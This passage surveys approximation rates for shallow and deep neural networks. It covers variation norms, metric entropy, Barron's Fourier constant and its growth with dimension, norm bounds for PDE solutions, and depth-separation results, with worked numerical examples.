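Siegel and Xu trace the history for the variation ball, the set of functions with variation norm at most 1. Makovoz reached the exponent 1/2 + 1/(2d) for certain sigmoids in 1996. Klusowski and Barron reached 1/2 + 1/d for ReLU and ReLU² in 2018, and Bach's arguments from geometric discrepancy theory give 1/2 + 3/(2d) for ReLU. Siegel and Xu then proved the exponent

1/2 + (2k+1)/(2d)

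for ReLU^k with any k, and showed that it cannot be improved.

The gain comes from grouping the units before sampling them. The inner weights and bias of a normalised unit have d degrees of freedom, d − 1 for the direction and one for the bias. We can therefore divide the set of possible values into n cells, each with a diameter δ of order n^(−1/d). We replace every unit in the target's mixture with a reference unit from the same cell, and use random sampling only for the difference between each unit and its reference unit. Maurey's lemma then gives an error of n^(−1/2) times the size of these differences.

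Moving a step unit's threshold by δ changes its output by 1 on a slab of inputs with volume of order δ, so the root-mean-square change is of order √δ. With δ of order n^(−1/d), this is n^(−1/(2d)), which is Makovoz's gain. A ReLU unit's output changes by only about δ, which gives Klusowski and Barron's gain of n^(−1/d).

Siegel and Xu used several reference units in each cell and interpolated between them, much as one fits a polynomial through a few points of a smooth curve. The derivative of a ReLU with respect to its parameters contains a step function, which changes by √δ across the cell. Linear interpolation therefore has an error of order δ·√δ, and the gain is n^(−3/(2d)). For ReLU^k, interpolation of degree k has an error of order δ^(k+1/2).

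| Units | Treatment of each cell | Exponent | d = 3 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bounded units | no grouping | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step-like sigmoids | grouping | 1/2 + 1/(2d) | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| ReLU | grouping | 1/2 + 1/d | 0.833 | 0.510 |
| ReLU | linear interpolation | 1/2 + 3/(2d) | 1.0 | 0.515 |
| ReLU² | quadratic interpolation | 1/2 + 5/(2d) | 1.333 | 0.525 |

With three inputs, the improvement is large. A thousand cells can divide each of the three parameter directions into ten pieces, and the error falls from about 0.03 to about 0.001, up to constants. With 100 inputs, dividing every direction in half would take about 10^30 cells. For a million units, the extra factor n^(−0.015) is 0.81, so it reduces the error by less than a fifth.

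The constants, which Siegel and Xu warn "may be quite large", can cancel even this small gain. For ReLU, their construction uses d + 1 reference units per cell and n sampled units, for a total of 102n when d = 100. If every other constant were 1, this guarantee would improve on n^(−1/2) only above about 10^69 units. In high dimension, then, a user can count only on the exponent 1/2. The extra term is still useful in theory because it is exact, and an exact rate can be used to measure the size of the variation ball.

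### Maximum errors, domains and other classes

The lemma on averages gives no rate for the maximum error, but finer arguments do. The rates of Klusowski and Barron hold for the maximum error up to logarithmic factors. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints*, report that the sharp exponent also holds for the maximum error, by a later result of Siegel. For ReLU, this exponent is (d+3)/(2d) on every bounded convex domain with an interior. The same result makes it possible to compress a huge network into a small one that uses only units from the original, with new outer weights whose total size is no larger.

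Yang and Shi then considered a norm in which some units count for less. A unit that switches on only in a small cap at the edge of the domain contributes little to the mean squared error, so it seems reasonable to allow it a larger outer weight. They multiply each outer weight by hθ^η, where h is the height of the cap and θ is its share of the volume, so a larger η reduces how much small caps add to the norm. The best exponent now depends on the shape of the domain. With three inputs and η = 2/5, it is 1 for a cube, 0.8 for a circular cylinder and 0.7 for a ball. A ball has room for far more separate small caps around its surface than a cube does. For the ball, their formula gives the original exponent of 1 as long as η is at most 1/4.

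Other classes of target functions also have exponents that don't depend on the dimension. In *Shallow Neural Network Approximation in Mixed Sobolev Spaces*, Li and Zhang (2026) studied functions of mixed smoothness α, which have α derivatives in every variable at the same time. For shallow ReLU^k networks, the best exponent in any dimension is the smaller of α and k + 1, up to logarithmic factors in the upper bound.

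Those factors can be enormous. For ReLU networks with 100 inputs and α = 1, the bound is 1/n times log n raised to a power greater than 322. At n = 1,000 this logarithmic factor exceeds 10^270, so the bound is far too large to be informative at any practical size. Li and Zhang do not claim that the power is the best possible, but the example shows that a dimension-free exponent on n does not guarantee a useful bound.

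### Measuring a class in bits

A parameter count includes each parameter once, however many digits it has. Mao and Xu argue for counting bits instead, and compare methods with the metric entropy, a limit that Kolmogorov introduced.

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree in advance on a list of 2^m functions. To describe a target f, the sender finds the nearest function on the list and transmits its index, which takes m bits. The metric entropy ε_m of a class is the worst-case error over the class for the best possible list. Equivalently, it is the smallest radius at which 2^m balls can cover the class.

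A point with more coordinates does not always take more bits to locate. With ten bits, one for each coordinate, we can locate a point in the ten-dimensional unit cube to within 0.25 in every coordinate. With the same number of bits, we can locate a single number between 0 and 1,000 only to within about 0.49.

Any two of the 96,560,646 cosines from the previous section are at least 1 apart, so a list with an entry closer than 1/2 to each cosine needs a different entry for each one. Identifying an entry takes 27 bits, since 26 bits can distinguish only about 67 million.

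Entropy limits what any family of networks can do. Suppose the networks in the family come within E of every target in a class. We can describe a target by describing the nearest network, and the total error is at most E plus the error in describing the network. No description in m bits can have a worst-case error below the entropy of the class, so

E ≥ ε_m(targets) − ε_m(networks)

for every m. To get a useful bound, choose m large enough to describe the networks almost perfectly.

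Shallow networks need few bits per parameter. As long as the outer weights stay bounded, a small error in a parameter causes a small error in the output. Sharing m bits equally among the (d+2)n parameters gives an output error of order n·2^(−m/((d+2)n)). Slightly more than 2 log₂ n bits per parameter make this error negligible. For 1,000 units and 100 inputs, that is about 20 bits per parameter, or two million bits for the whole network.

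Siegel and Xu proved that the entropy of the variation ball for ReLU^k is of order

m^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)).

The proof of the lower bound in this estimate extends a construction of Makovoz to find many nearly perpendicular functions inside the ball, which play the same role as the cosines above. Since N = (d+2)n parameters take about N log N bits, the error of a shallow network cannot fall faster than (N log N)^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)), which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

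*Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) shows that letting the sum of the outer weights grow with n does not improve the exponent, as long as the size of each weight is limited.

### As small as a class with 51.5 derivatives

Functions with r square-integrable derivatives have an entropy of order m^(−r/d), by a theorem of Birman and Solomyak. Mao and Xu compare this with the entropy of the variation ball. The two rates are equal when

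r = (d + 2k + 1)/2.

For ReLU and 100 inputs, r is 51.5, so the variation ball is as small, measured by how fast its entropy falls, as a class of functions with 51.5 derivatives. Polynomials approximate functions in that class at the rate N^(−0.515), and shallow networks approximate functions in the variation ball at the same rate. Because the rates match, Mao and Xu credit the dimension-free rate to the small size of the class rather than to the architecture.

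The rates of several methods can also be converted from parameters to bits. For polynomials, sparse grids and shallow networks, an error in a parameter changes the output by at most that error times a power of N, so a constant multiple of log N bits per parameter is enough. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Targets | Method | Error with N parameters | Error with m bits | Entropy limit |
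|---|---|---|---|---|
| r derivatives | polynomials | N^(−r/d) | m^(−r/d) | m^(−r/d) |
| Mixed derivatives up to order 2 in each variable | sparse grids | N^(−2) | m^(−2) | m^(−2) |
| ReLU variation ball | shallow ReLU networks | N^(−1/2−3/(2d)) | m^(−1/2−3/(2d)) | m^(−1/2−3/(2d)) |
| r derivatives | deep ReLU networks | N^(−2r/d) | m^(−2r/(3d)) | m^(−r/d) |

Polynomials, sparse grids and shallow networks all reach the entropy limit on their own classes. Only deep networks seem to do better than this limit when we count parameters, and this advantage disappears when we count bits.

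### Where deep networks hide the cost

In 2018, Yarotsky discovered the faster rate of deep networks, which researchers call superconvergence. The networks have a fixed width and become deeper as N grows. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters at this rate, compared with 1,024 times as many at the classical rate.

An error in an early weight passes through all the later layers, and each layer can magnify it. In Mao and Xu's bound, each layer multiplies the error by up to (W+1)M, where W is the width and M is the size of the largest weight. The construction they analyse allows M to grow exponentially with the depth, so the error can grow across all layers by a factor of 2 to a power of order N². Controlling this growth takes on the order of N² bits per parameter, or N³ bits for the whole network. If m is the total number of bits, an error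 of N^(−2r/d) in the number of parameters becomes m^(−2r/(3d)), which is worse than the rate for polynomials.

Mao and Xu point out that N² bits per parameter are enough, but that a better construction might need fewer. The table therefore does not prove that deep networks are worse than polynomials. However, the entropy limit does rule out any real gain. An error of order N^(−2r/d) on this class requires at least of order N² bits in total, so the N parameters need of order N bits each. Up to constants, a network with a million parameters would need a million bits for each one, while common number formats have 16 or 32.

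The most extreme case is the first section's three-parameter formula for continuous functions on [0,1]:

θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos⌊θ_3 x⌋).

Rounding down, written ⌊ ⌋, cuts the interval into numbered pieces, and the inner cosine turns the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... into values with no whole-number relation between them. Multiplying by a huge θ_2 winds these values around the circle many times. By a theorem of Kronecker, for any positions we choose on the circle, some θ_2 brings each value close to its chosen position. The outer cosine and θ_1 then give each piece the height we want. Each additional piece makes a suitable θ_2 rarer by roughly the same factor, so the number of digits in θ_2 grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

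Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, worked out the exchange rate between the number of weights and their precision. Their targets are Hölder functions, which change by at most h^β when the input moves by h, with β between 0 and 1. For networks of fixed depth, width N and B bits per parameter, the best possible error is of order

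(N²B)^(−β/d).

A layer of width N has N² weights, so N²B is the total number of bits up to a constant, and the formula is the entropy limit again. Only the total matters, so one can use many weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, or a few weights with many digits.

This lower bound holds for every activation, but the networks that reach it use a special activation built from a triangular wave and an exponential curve. With ReLU networks of fixed depth, the error stays at or above order (N² log N)^(−β/d) however large or precise the weights are, so reducing it further requires a wider or deeper network.

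With the special activation, a network with six hidden layers and 8d + 27 non-zero parameters can reach any accuracy. For ten inputs, that is 107 parameters. But for Lipschitz functions and an error of 0.1, the largest weight needs on the order of ten billion digits, while the grid method of the first section needed ten billion numbers. The number of digits therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of parameters did in the grid method.

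The curse of dimensionality also affects the number of training examples needed. Li and colleagues show that with M noisy examples, every balanced choice of width and precision gives a squared error of order M^(−2β/(2β+d)), the best order any method can achieve on this class. At this rate, halving the squared error for Lipschitz functions takes 64 times as many examples with ten variables and about 2 × 10^15 times as many with 100.

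### Equal entropy, different functions

Mao and Xu argue convincingly against the claim that networks escape a limit that applies to other methods. Their argument is less convincing as a reason for treating the variation ball and the smooth class as interchangeable, because entropy measures how many distinguishable functions a class contains, not which ones.

The smooth functions are only part of the variation space. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (2026) relies on a theorem by Mao and others that the ReLU variation space contains every function with enough square-integrable derivatives, and that the required number of derivatives is the smallest that entropy permits. With 100 inputs, that number is 51.5. But the variation space also contains each individual ReLU unit, which has fewer than 1.5 derivatives in the mean-square sense. Adding all the functions with kinks along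 hyperplanes to the smooth ones does not change the entropy rate.

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, examined the same question for Barron's original class. Classical error rates have the form n^(−smoothness/d), so an error of n^(−1/2) would normally require about d/2 derivatives. Schavemaker gives an example of a Barron function with far fewer. The jagged function from the section on norms is another example. It has C_f = 1 and no second derivative, and both remain true when it is treated as a function of 100 inputs that depends on only one of them. Judged by classical smoothness, Barron's class does escape the curse.

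Schavemaker then shows that all Barron functions share another kind of smoothness, defined by splitting a function into an angular part and a radial part. Spherical harmonics, the waves on a sphere, describe how the function varies with direction. The Mellin transform, a Fourier transform in the logarithm of the distance from the origin, describes how it varies with distance. Derivatives defined through this transform lead to new function spaces. One of these spaces contains Barron's class and lies inside a space of infinitely wide networks, and the norm does not increase from one space to the next larger one. Schavemaker concludes that in terms of this smoothness, Barron's class does not escape the curse of dimensionality after all.

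Calling a class of functions "smooth" would be circular if it meant only that networks approximate the class well. Schavemaker's definition mostly avoids this because it uses harmonics and derivatives, not hidden units. It identifies a kind of regularity that suits shallow networks and that ordinary derivatives don't capture. This explains why networks do well on these functions, which remain just as hard to approximate with polynomials or splines.

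### What is left of the advantage

A small entropy guarantees that every target has a short description, but not that a given method can produce one. The smooth class and the variation ball have the same entropy rate. Polynomials, whose basis functions are fixed in advance, reach that rate on the smooth class, but no fixed-feature method reaches it on the variation ball. As the previous section showed, the best exponent for fixed features on the variation ball is only 0.015 with 100 inputs.

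Each of the cosines can be described in 27 bits, yet even 48 million fixed functions cannot approximate all of them well. The functions in a class can thus have short descriptions even when the class is nearly impossible to approximate by any method with fixed features. Mao and Xu are right that the network's rate depends on the class being small, but the network also provides an explicit code for this class, with about 20 bits per parameter in the example above. The code is short because the network's directions are adjustable.

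Other non-linear methods might match the exponent of shallow networks on this class. Siegel and Xu show that no method can improve on it if the method's parameters depend continuously on the target, or if small errors in the parameters can cause only small errors in the output. These conditions are reasonable, and they exclude devices like the three-parameter formula.

The advantage is limited to suitable targets. Along any straight line, a shallow ReLU network with n units is piecewise linear with at most n bends, so its error on a curved target cannot fall faster than n^(−2), however smooth the target is. Li and Zhang prove this limit for their classes of mixed smoothness. Mao and Xu give a related example with a very smooth spectral Barron class, for which the entropy would permit an exponent of about 2.52 with 100 inputs. Shallow ReLU networks are known to achieve an exponent of 2, and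 because the number of bends is limited, no choice of weights can improve on it.

All these comparisons also hold d fixed as m grows, and they omit constants that depend on d. For polynomials with 100 inputs, the rate applies only at sizes too large to build, whereas Maurey's bound holds for any number of units. At practical network sizes, the guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the target's variation norm.

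## Whether the norm itself grows with the dimension

On a ball of radius r, Barron's theorem guarantees a squared error of ε with (2rC_f)²/ε units. If each added input multiplied C_f by 1.1, a hundred inputs would multiply the required number of units by about 190 million. The curse of dimensionality would then reappear in the constant C_f. Barron warned of this. C_f is an integral over a d-dimensional space of frequencies, and he wrote that "it is not surprising that often it can be exponentially large in d". He therefore catalogued functions for which he could compute or bound C_f.

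### Barron's catalogue

The entries with the smallest C_f are the ridge functions g(a·x), where a has length 1. All the waves in such a function point along a, so the d-dimensional integral reduces to the one-dimensional integral of |t||ĝ(t)|, which does not depend on d. C_f of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the individual constants, so the constant for a sum of 50 ridge functions is at most 50 times the largest of their individual constants.

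Positive definite functions, which statisticians use to describe correlations in random fields, are the next cheapest. Their Fourier transforms are never negative. At x = 0 every wave equals 1, so the amplitudes add up to f(0). For the same reason, the amplitudes multiplied by |ω|² add up to −∇²f(0), where ∇²f is the sum of the d second derivatives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

C_f ≤ √(f(0) · (−∇²f(0))).

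The behaviour of f at one point therefore bounds the integral. If each second derivative there is moderate, C_f is at most of order √d, as for the Gaussian bump. Shrinking the bump to a tenth of its width multiplies C_f by ten, so a weighted sum of bumps at least that wide, with total weight V, has C_f at most 10V√d.

Barron's rule for products shows where exponential growth can come from. The total amplitude A of a function is the integral of |f̂(ω)|. A product of two functions has a total amplitude of at most A_1A_2 and a C_f of at most A_1C_2 + A_2C_1. For d factors with the same A and C, the bound on C_f is dA^(d−1)C. The Gaussian bump is a product of d one-variable bumps with A = 1, so its bound is dC, which grows only linearly with d. With A = 1.1 and 100 factors, A^(d−1) is about 12,500.

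Radial functions depend only on |x|. Their C_f is an integral over r = |ω| that contains the factor r^d, and Barron concluded that it is typically exponentially large in d, with the Gaussian as an exception. A small change to the Gaussian is enough to lose the exception. Take

f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) cos(|x|²/2).

On the unit ball this function declines smoothly from 1 at the centre to 0.53 at the surface, yet with 100 inputs its C_f is about 300 million, compared with 10 for the plain bump. C_f is large because the function is the real part of a product of d complex factors, each with a total amplitude of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. With d = 100, the product has a total amplitude of 2^25.

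This number doesn't determine how hard the function is to approximate, because C_f depends on f over the whole space, where the cosine oscillates faster and faster, while the network only has to approximate f on the ball. Barron's theorem allows any extension of f beyond the ball, but Barron left open how to find the one with the smallest constant.

Enough smoothness guarantees that C_f is finite, but C_f can still be very large. Barron proved that C_f is finite on every ball if all partial derivatives of order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 are continuous. His proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound C_f in terms of the sum of the mean squares of all the high-order derivatives. A function of 100 variables has about 10^41 different partial derivatives of order 52, so the sum can be enormous even if every term is small. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*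 (2026) restates a more precise result by Liao and Ming. They showed that 1 + d/2 orders of mean-square smoothness are enough for a finite norm, but that a finite norm implies only about one order. With 100 inputs, the gap is about 50 orders.

### One unit, four norms

Barron wrote functions of d yes-or-no inputs, coded as 0 and 1, as weighted sums of the 2^d waves that equal 1 or −1 at every corner of the cube. C_f is then at most πd times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a decision tree with T nodes, that sum is at most T, so C_f is at most πTd. For comparing two 50-bit integers, which takes 100 inputs, C_f is at most about 16,000. Parity is a single wave, so its C_f is only πd.

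The majority function, which is 1 if more than half of the inputs are 1, looks far worse by this measure. Barron, citing work by Siu and Bruck, noted that its coefficient sum grows faster than any polynomial in d. But a single step unit computes the function exactly by adding up the inputs and comparing the sum with d/2.

Most of this discrepancy comes from how the formula fills in the space between the corners. With 101 inputs, the sum at every corner is a whole number, so the function can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 50 to 51, and no input lands in between. Suppose the slope of this rise is a triangle with base 1 and height 2. A triangle is positive definite, so the slope's Fourier amplitudes add up to its height, 2. The sum differs from its value at the centre of the cube by at most d/2, so Barron's constant for this extension is at most 2 · d/2 = d.

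| Way of building majority with 101 inputs | Norm |
|---|---|
| One step unit | 1 |
| Two ReLU units with inner weights of length 1 | 2√d ≈ 20 |
| Smooth ridge function, Barron's constant | at most d = 101 |
| The 2^d waves on the corners, Barron's constant | 1.4 × 10^16 |

The bound in the last row calls for more than 10^32 units for a function that needs only one. A large Fourier constant therefore doesn't show that a target is hard for a network. Proving that a target is hard requires a lower bound on the variation norm, which must hold for every possible way of building the target.

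### What happens for typical functions

Kůrková and Sanguineti proved probabilistic lower bounds of this kind for yes-or-no functions chosen at random, which have no structure. To illustrate the argument, suppose a fair coin toss sets the target to 1 or −1 at each of the 2^100 corners of a 100-dimensional cube. The target's correlation with one fixed step unit that also takes the values 1 and −1 is the average of their product over the corners. This is an average of 2^100 coin tosses, so it is typically about 10^(−15) in size.

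On the corners there are at most 2^10,000 different step units. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of coin tosses strays from zero, shows that almost certainly every unit's correlation with the target is below 1.1 × 10^(−13). Suppose a mixture with total outer weight V equals the target. The target's mean square, which is 1, then equals the sum of the units' correlations with the target, weighted as in the mixture, so it is at most V × 1.1 × 10^(−13). The variation norm is therefore at least nine trillion.

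"Typical" here means that every assignment of answers to corners is equally likely. Changing one input then flips the answer half the time, and the answers at a billion corners give no information about the next one. If real tasks were like this, no method could learn them from examples. People and machines do learn from examples, which is good evidence that real targets are not typical in this sense.

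Lipschitz functions have more structure. Bach's trade-off between norm and error, described earlier, shows that a Lipschitz target that uses all d inputs can be approximated to within ε with a norm of order ε^(−(d+1)/2), up to a logarithm. With 100 inputs, halving the error multiplies this norm by about 10^15. Bach's theorem only shows that a norm of this size is enough, and his lower bounds concern the smaller kernel space. But the metric entropies from the previous section show that no smaller exponent is enough for the variation norm either. Describing a Lipschitz function to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits, and describing a function of variation norm V to the same accuracy takes on the order of (V/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) bits. If functions of norm V come within ε of every Lipschitz function, the second number must be at least of the same order as the first, so V must be at least of order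 ε^(−(d+1)/2).

This statement is about the worst Lipschitz functions. Matt, Riegler and Voigtlaender (2026), in *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory*, showed that in one natural sense most Lipschitz functions are no easier. They constructed a probability distribution that is spread as widely over a class of functions as the class allows, so every small ball of functions has an extremely small probability. Their construction works for closed, bounded and convex classes whose entropy grows fast enough, including the class of Lipschitz functions with bounded values.

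A short proof shows that most functions are hard to approximate. A code with m bits can output at most 2^m functions. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, a ball of radius ε has probability at most about exp(−cε^(−d)), where the power of 1/ε can be taken as close to d as one likes. The functions that the code describes to within ε therefore have total probability at most about 2^m exp(−cε^(−d)). If ε falls faster than m^(−1/d), the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows, and the probability goes to zero. The transition at 1/d is therefore sharp. Some code achieves error of order m^(−s) on the whole class for every s below 1/d, but for s above 1/d, any fixed code achieves this only on a set of probability zero. Matt and colleagues prove similar transitions for approximation by neural networks, provided that network size controls how many distinguishable functions the networks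 can produce.

Functions with a finite variation norm have codes with an exponent of about 1/2 + 3/(2d), which is larger than 1/d, so almost every Lipschitz function under this distribution has an infinite variation norm. But the distribution also gives probability zero to the set of functions with one more derivative and to the set of polynomials. Matt and colleagues built it to be as spread out as possible, not to describe the functions people want to approximate, so the result doesn't tell us whether those functions have a finite variation norm.

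Barron was optimistic because scientists and engineers often build functions from simpler ones by shifting, scaling, adding and composing, and his catalogue includes rules for these operations. This is a reasonable guess about real targets, but it doesn't guarantee a small constant, since the product rule shows that a long chain of operations can multiply it at every step.

### Norms that follow from an equation

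For some targets, we can bound the norm using a differential equation that the target solves. Grid methods need on the order of ε^(−d) points to solve such equations, so a moderate norm would be useful.

The simplest case is −∇²u + u = f on the whole space, with f given and u unknown. Applying −∇² to a wave multiplies it by |ω|², so the equation becomes

(1 + |ω|²) û(ω) = f̂(ω).

Each amplitude of u is the corresponding amplitude of f divided by 1 + |ω|². Since |ω| is at most half of 1 + |ω|², C_u is at most half the total amplitude of f in any dimension. The solution is also two orders smoother than f, in the sense that its norm can include two more powers of |ω| in the weight and stay finite.

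Lu, Lu and Wang (2021), in *A Priori Generalization Analysis of the Deep Ritz Method*, proved a version for the unit cube when the solution's slope across the boundary is zero. They expanded functions in products of cosines, which satisfy this condition automatically. For the Poisson equation −∇²u = f, where f averages to zero, the norm of the solution is at most d times the norm of f. The factor d appears because their norm measures a frequency by the sum of its coordinates, whose square can be d times the squared Euclidean length. If f has norm 1, then 116d²/ε² ReLU units are enough to approximate the solution and its gradient to within ε. This number grows only quadratically with d, though it reaches 116 million for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

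Lu and colleagues also treated the static Schrödinger equation −∇²u + Vu = f, where the potential V is bounded below by a positive constant and has a finite spectral norm. Multiplying u by V mixes the waves, so one can no longer solve for each amplitude separately. They used Fredholm theory, which shows that a bound exists without giving its size. The constant in their bound depends on V and d in an unspecified way and could grow exponentially with d. *A Regularity Theory for Static Schrödinger Equations* (2022) studied the same question on the whole space.

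An explicit bound for coefficients that vary in space came from Chen, Lu and Lu (2021), in *On the Representation of Solutions to Elliptic PDEs in Barron Spaces*. Their equation is

−∇·(A∇u) + cu = f,

where A(x) is a symmetric matrix that describes, for example, how well a material conducts heat in each direction. They assume that A and c stay between positive bounds and that f, c and every entry of A are mixtures of hidden units with bounded inner weights. They do not show that the solution itself has a finite norm. Instead, they prove that some function within ε of it, counting errors in the gradient too, has a norm of at most order d^(C log(1/ε)) when the units are cosines.

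The bound has this form because the proof approaches the solution by iteration. The number of steps grows like log(1/ε), and each step can multiply the norm by a power of d. For a fixed ε the bound is polynomial in d, but the power rises as ε shrinks. If C were 1, then with 100 inputs the bound would be about 40,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 6.5 × 10^13 for ε = 0.001. The second figure is far smaller than the 10^300 points of a grid, but still too large to be useful in practice.

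Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces*, removed d from the bound altogether and allowed an extra term b·∇u. They split each coefficient into a constant and a variation around it. Let μ be the smaller of two numbers, the constant part of c and the smallest eigenvalue of the constant part of A. If the spectral norms of all the variations add up to at most K, and K is less than μ, the norm of the solution is at most

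2(μ + K)/(μ(μ − K))

times the norm of f. With μ = 1 and K = 1/2 this factor is 6. On any region of volume 1, 36/ε² cosine units then approximate the solution and its first two derivatives to within ε, as long as f has norm 1.

In this theorem the dimension enters through the assumption. A has d² entries, and their variations all count towards K. With 100 inputs, the variations of all 10,000 entries can have norms totalling at most 1/2. If only the 100 diagonal entries vary, and each variation has a norm of just 0.01, the total is already 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues argue that a smallness condition on A is more than a technicality, because without one the equation can stop being elliptic. Their example is weaker than it looks because f is the standard Gaussian density, whose norm with 100 inputs is about 10^(−40), so the zero function is already an excellent approximation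 to the solution. But the same count of 36/ε² holds for the bump exp(−|x|²/2), which has norm 1, so the guarantee is meaningful there.

### Sharp tips and boundaries

The equations of quantum chemistry are harder because the potential is infinite wherever two particles meet. *The regularity of electronic wave functions in Barron spaces* (2025) proves that the wave functions of bound electrons have finite spectral norms of every order s below 1. The norm of order s weights the amplitude at each frequency ω by roughly |ω|^s. Barron's theorem requires a finite norm of order 1, so these wave functions fall just outside the class it covers.

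The ground state of the hydrogen atom, for example, is proportional to exp(−|x|), which has a sharp tip at the nucleus, so its Fourier transform falls off like 1/|ω|⁴. In three dimensions, the high-frequency part of the norm then behaves like the integral of |ω|^(s−4)|ω|² over large |ω|, which is finite only for s below 1. *Barron regularity of many particle Schrödinger eigenfunctions* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a broad range of singular potentials.

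Order 1 is more than enough for the wave functions to achieve the 1/n rate. According to *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025), order 1/2 is enough for the squared error to fall as 1/n. The first proof had a constant that could grow exponentially with the dimension, but later work replaced it with a universal constant. However, a molecule with N electrons has 3N inputs, and even knowing that the norm is finite, we can't infer how fast it grows with N.

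Boundaries can destroy the regularity even for the simplest equations. In the earlier example of a heated plate, the temperature inside was generally not in Barron space, even when the temperature along the edge was. Wojtowytsch points out that deeper ReLU networks with bounded weights don't help, because they represent only functions with bounded slopes, and the solution's slope is unbounded. The approximation he found for rectangular plates, whose norm grows only like log(1/ε), also exists for half-spaces in any dimension.

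### Changing the units to suit the target

The norm depends on both the dictionary and the target, so a different kind of hidden unit can lower it. Barron suggested giving the network the squares of the inputs as well as the inputs. A step unit can then switch on at the surface of an ellipsoid, rather than only at a hyperplane.

This change doubles the number of inputs from d to 2d, but it makes every radial function a ridge function, because |x|² is a sum of the new inputs. The bump multiplied by cos(|x|²/2) had a C_f of about 300 million. On the unit ball it falls steadily from 1 to 0.53 as |x|² goes from 0 to 1, so step units in |x|² can build it with a total outer weight of 0.47 in any number of dimensions. Maurey's lemma then guarantees a squared error below 0.06/n.

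Abdeljawad, Carioni and Cordero (2026), in *Approximation Rates for Metaplectic Neural Networks*, change the units themselves. They multiply each ordinary unit by a chirp, a wave whose frequency changes steadily from place to place:

σ(w·x + b) cos(πx·Qx − θ).

Here Q is a symmetric matrix that all the units share. When Q = 0 and θ = 0, these are ordinary hidden units. The matching norm replaces the Fourier transform with a more general one, the metaplectic transform. For functions with a finite norm of this kind, the root-mean-square error provably falls like n^(−1/2). In the same example, Q can be chosen so that πx·Qx = |x|²/2. Multiplying each unit of any network that approximates the plain bump by cos(|x|²/2) then gives a network that approximates the difficult function with the same number of units and no larger an error, since a cosine never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

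The choice of chirps comes from physics. When a quantum particle moves in a quadratic potential, such as that of a spring, its wave function evolves exactly by a metaplectic transform. Abdeljawad and colleagues trained a deep network of such units on this problem, and it was more accurate than a standard network. The difference grew as they added more modes of vibration to the solution. Because they built the problem's structure into the units, the experiment supports matching the dictionary to the problem, but it doesn't test the constants in their theorem.

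If the dictionary contains the target, the target's norm is at most 1, so a small norm means little unless the dictionary is fixed before the target is seen. Larger dictionaries also take longer to search and require more bits to specify each unit. For example, giving each unit its own matrix Q would add 5,050 parameters per unit in a network with 100 inputs.

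## What depth adds: composing functions of few variables

Barron suggested giving a network the squares of its inputs, which turns every radial function into a ridge function. With a second hidden layer, the network can compute the squares itself. On the unit ball, about 100 ReLU units can approximate each x_i² to within 0.0001 with 100 line segments. So for 100 inputs, about 10,000 units in the first hidden layer compute |x|² to within 0.01, and the second hidden layer can apply any reasonable one-variable function to the result.

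A shallow network cannot work this way. It adds up functions that each vary in one direction, whereas a radial function can vary in every direction, as *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) explains. This intuition does not prove that depth helps, because the majority function also looked extremely difficult by one norm and turned out to need only a single unit. A proof has to rule out every shallow network of moderate size.

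### A function that one hidden layer cannot match

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can need exponentially more units in d than a network with two to approximate the same function. (They count the output as a layer, so their "3-layer" networks have two hidden layers.) For every large enough d, they constructed an input distribution and an almost radial function g with values between −2 and 2. A network with two hidden layers computes g with a width of order d^(19/4). Any network with one hidden layer and at most ce^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. This lower bound holds however large the shallow network's weights are, and even if each unit has its own activation.

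The proof compares Fourier transforms. Eldan and Shamir chose inputs with density φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of a function that equals 1 on a ball of volume 1 and radius R, and 0 outside it. The mean squared error between f and g is then the squared distance between fφ and gφ. The Fourier transform preserves distances, so the error is also the squared distance between the transforms of fφ and gφ.

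A ridge function varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform is zero except on the line through the origin in that direction. Multiplying the function by φ spreads that line into a tube of radius R. If f is a shallow network with k units, the transform of fφ is therefore zero outside k such tubes. At distance 2R or more from the origin, a tube covers only directions within 30 degrees of its axis. With 100 inputs, those are fewer than one in 10^30 of all directions, so even a billion tubes leave almost everything beyond 2R uncovered.

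The target must therefore have a large part of its Fourier transform beyond radius 2R, spread over all directions. Any radial function has a transform spread evenly over directions. For the high frequencies, Eldan and Shamir divided the region between two radii of order √d into about d² thin shells and assigned +1 or −1 to each, except for some shells where φ is too small, which got 0. Each shell has at least a quarter of its squared norm at frequencies beyond 2R. With random signs, the cross terms between shells vanish on average, as in Maurey's lemma, so the sum keeps at least that share on average, and some choice of signs does at least as well. Smoothing the jumps between shells then gives a function that the deeper network can compute.

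The variation norm of g must therefore also be exponentially large in d. If step units with total outer weight V could represent g, Maurey's lemma would give a squared error of at most V²/n with n units. The error stays above c until n is exponentially large, so V must be at least of order e^(cd/2).

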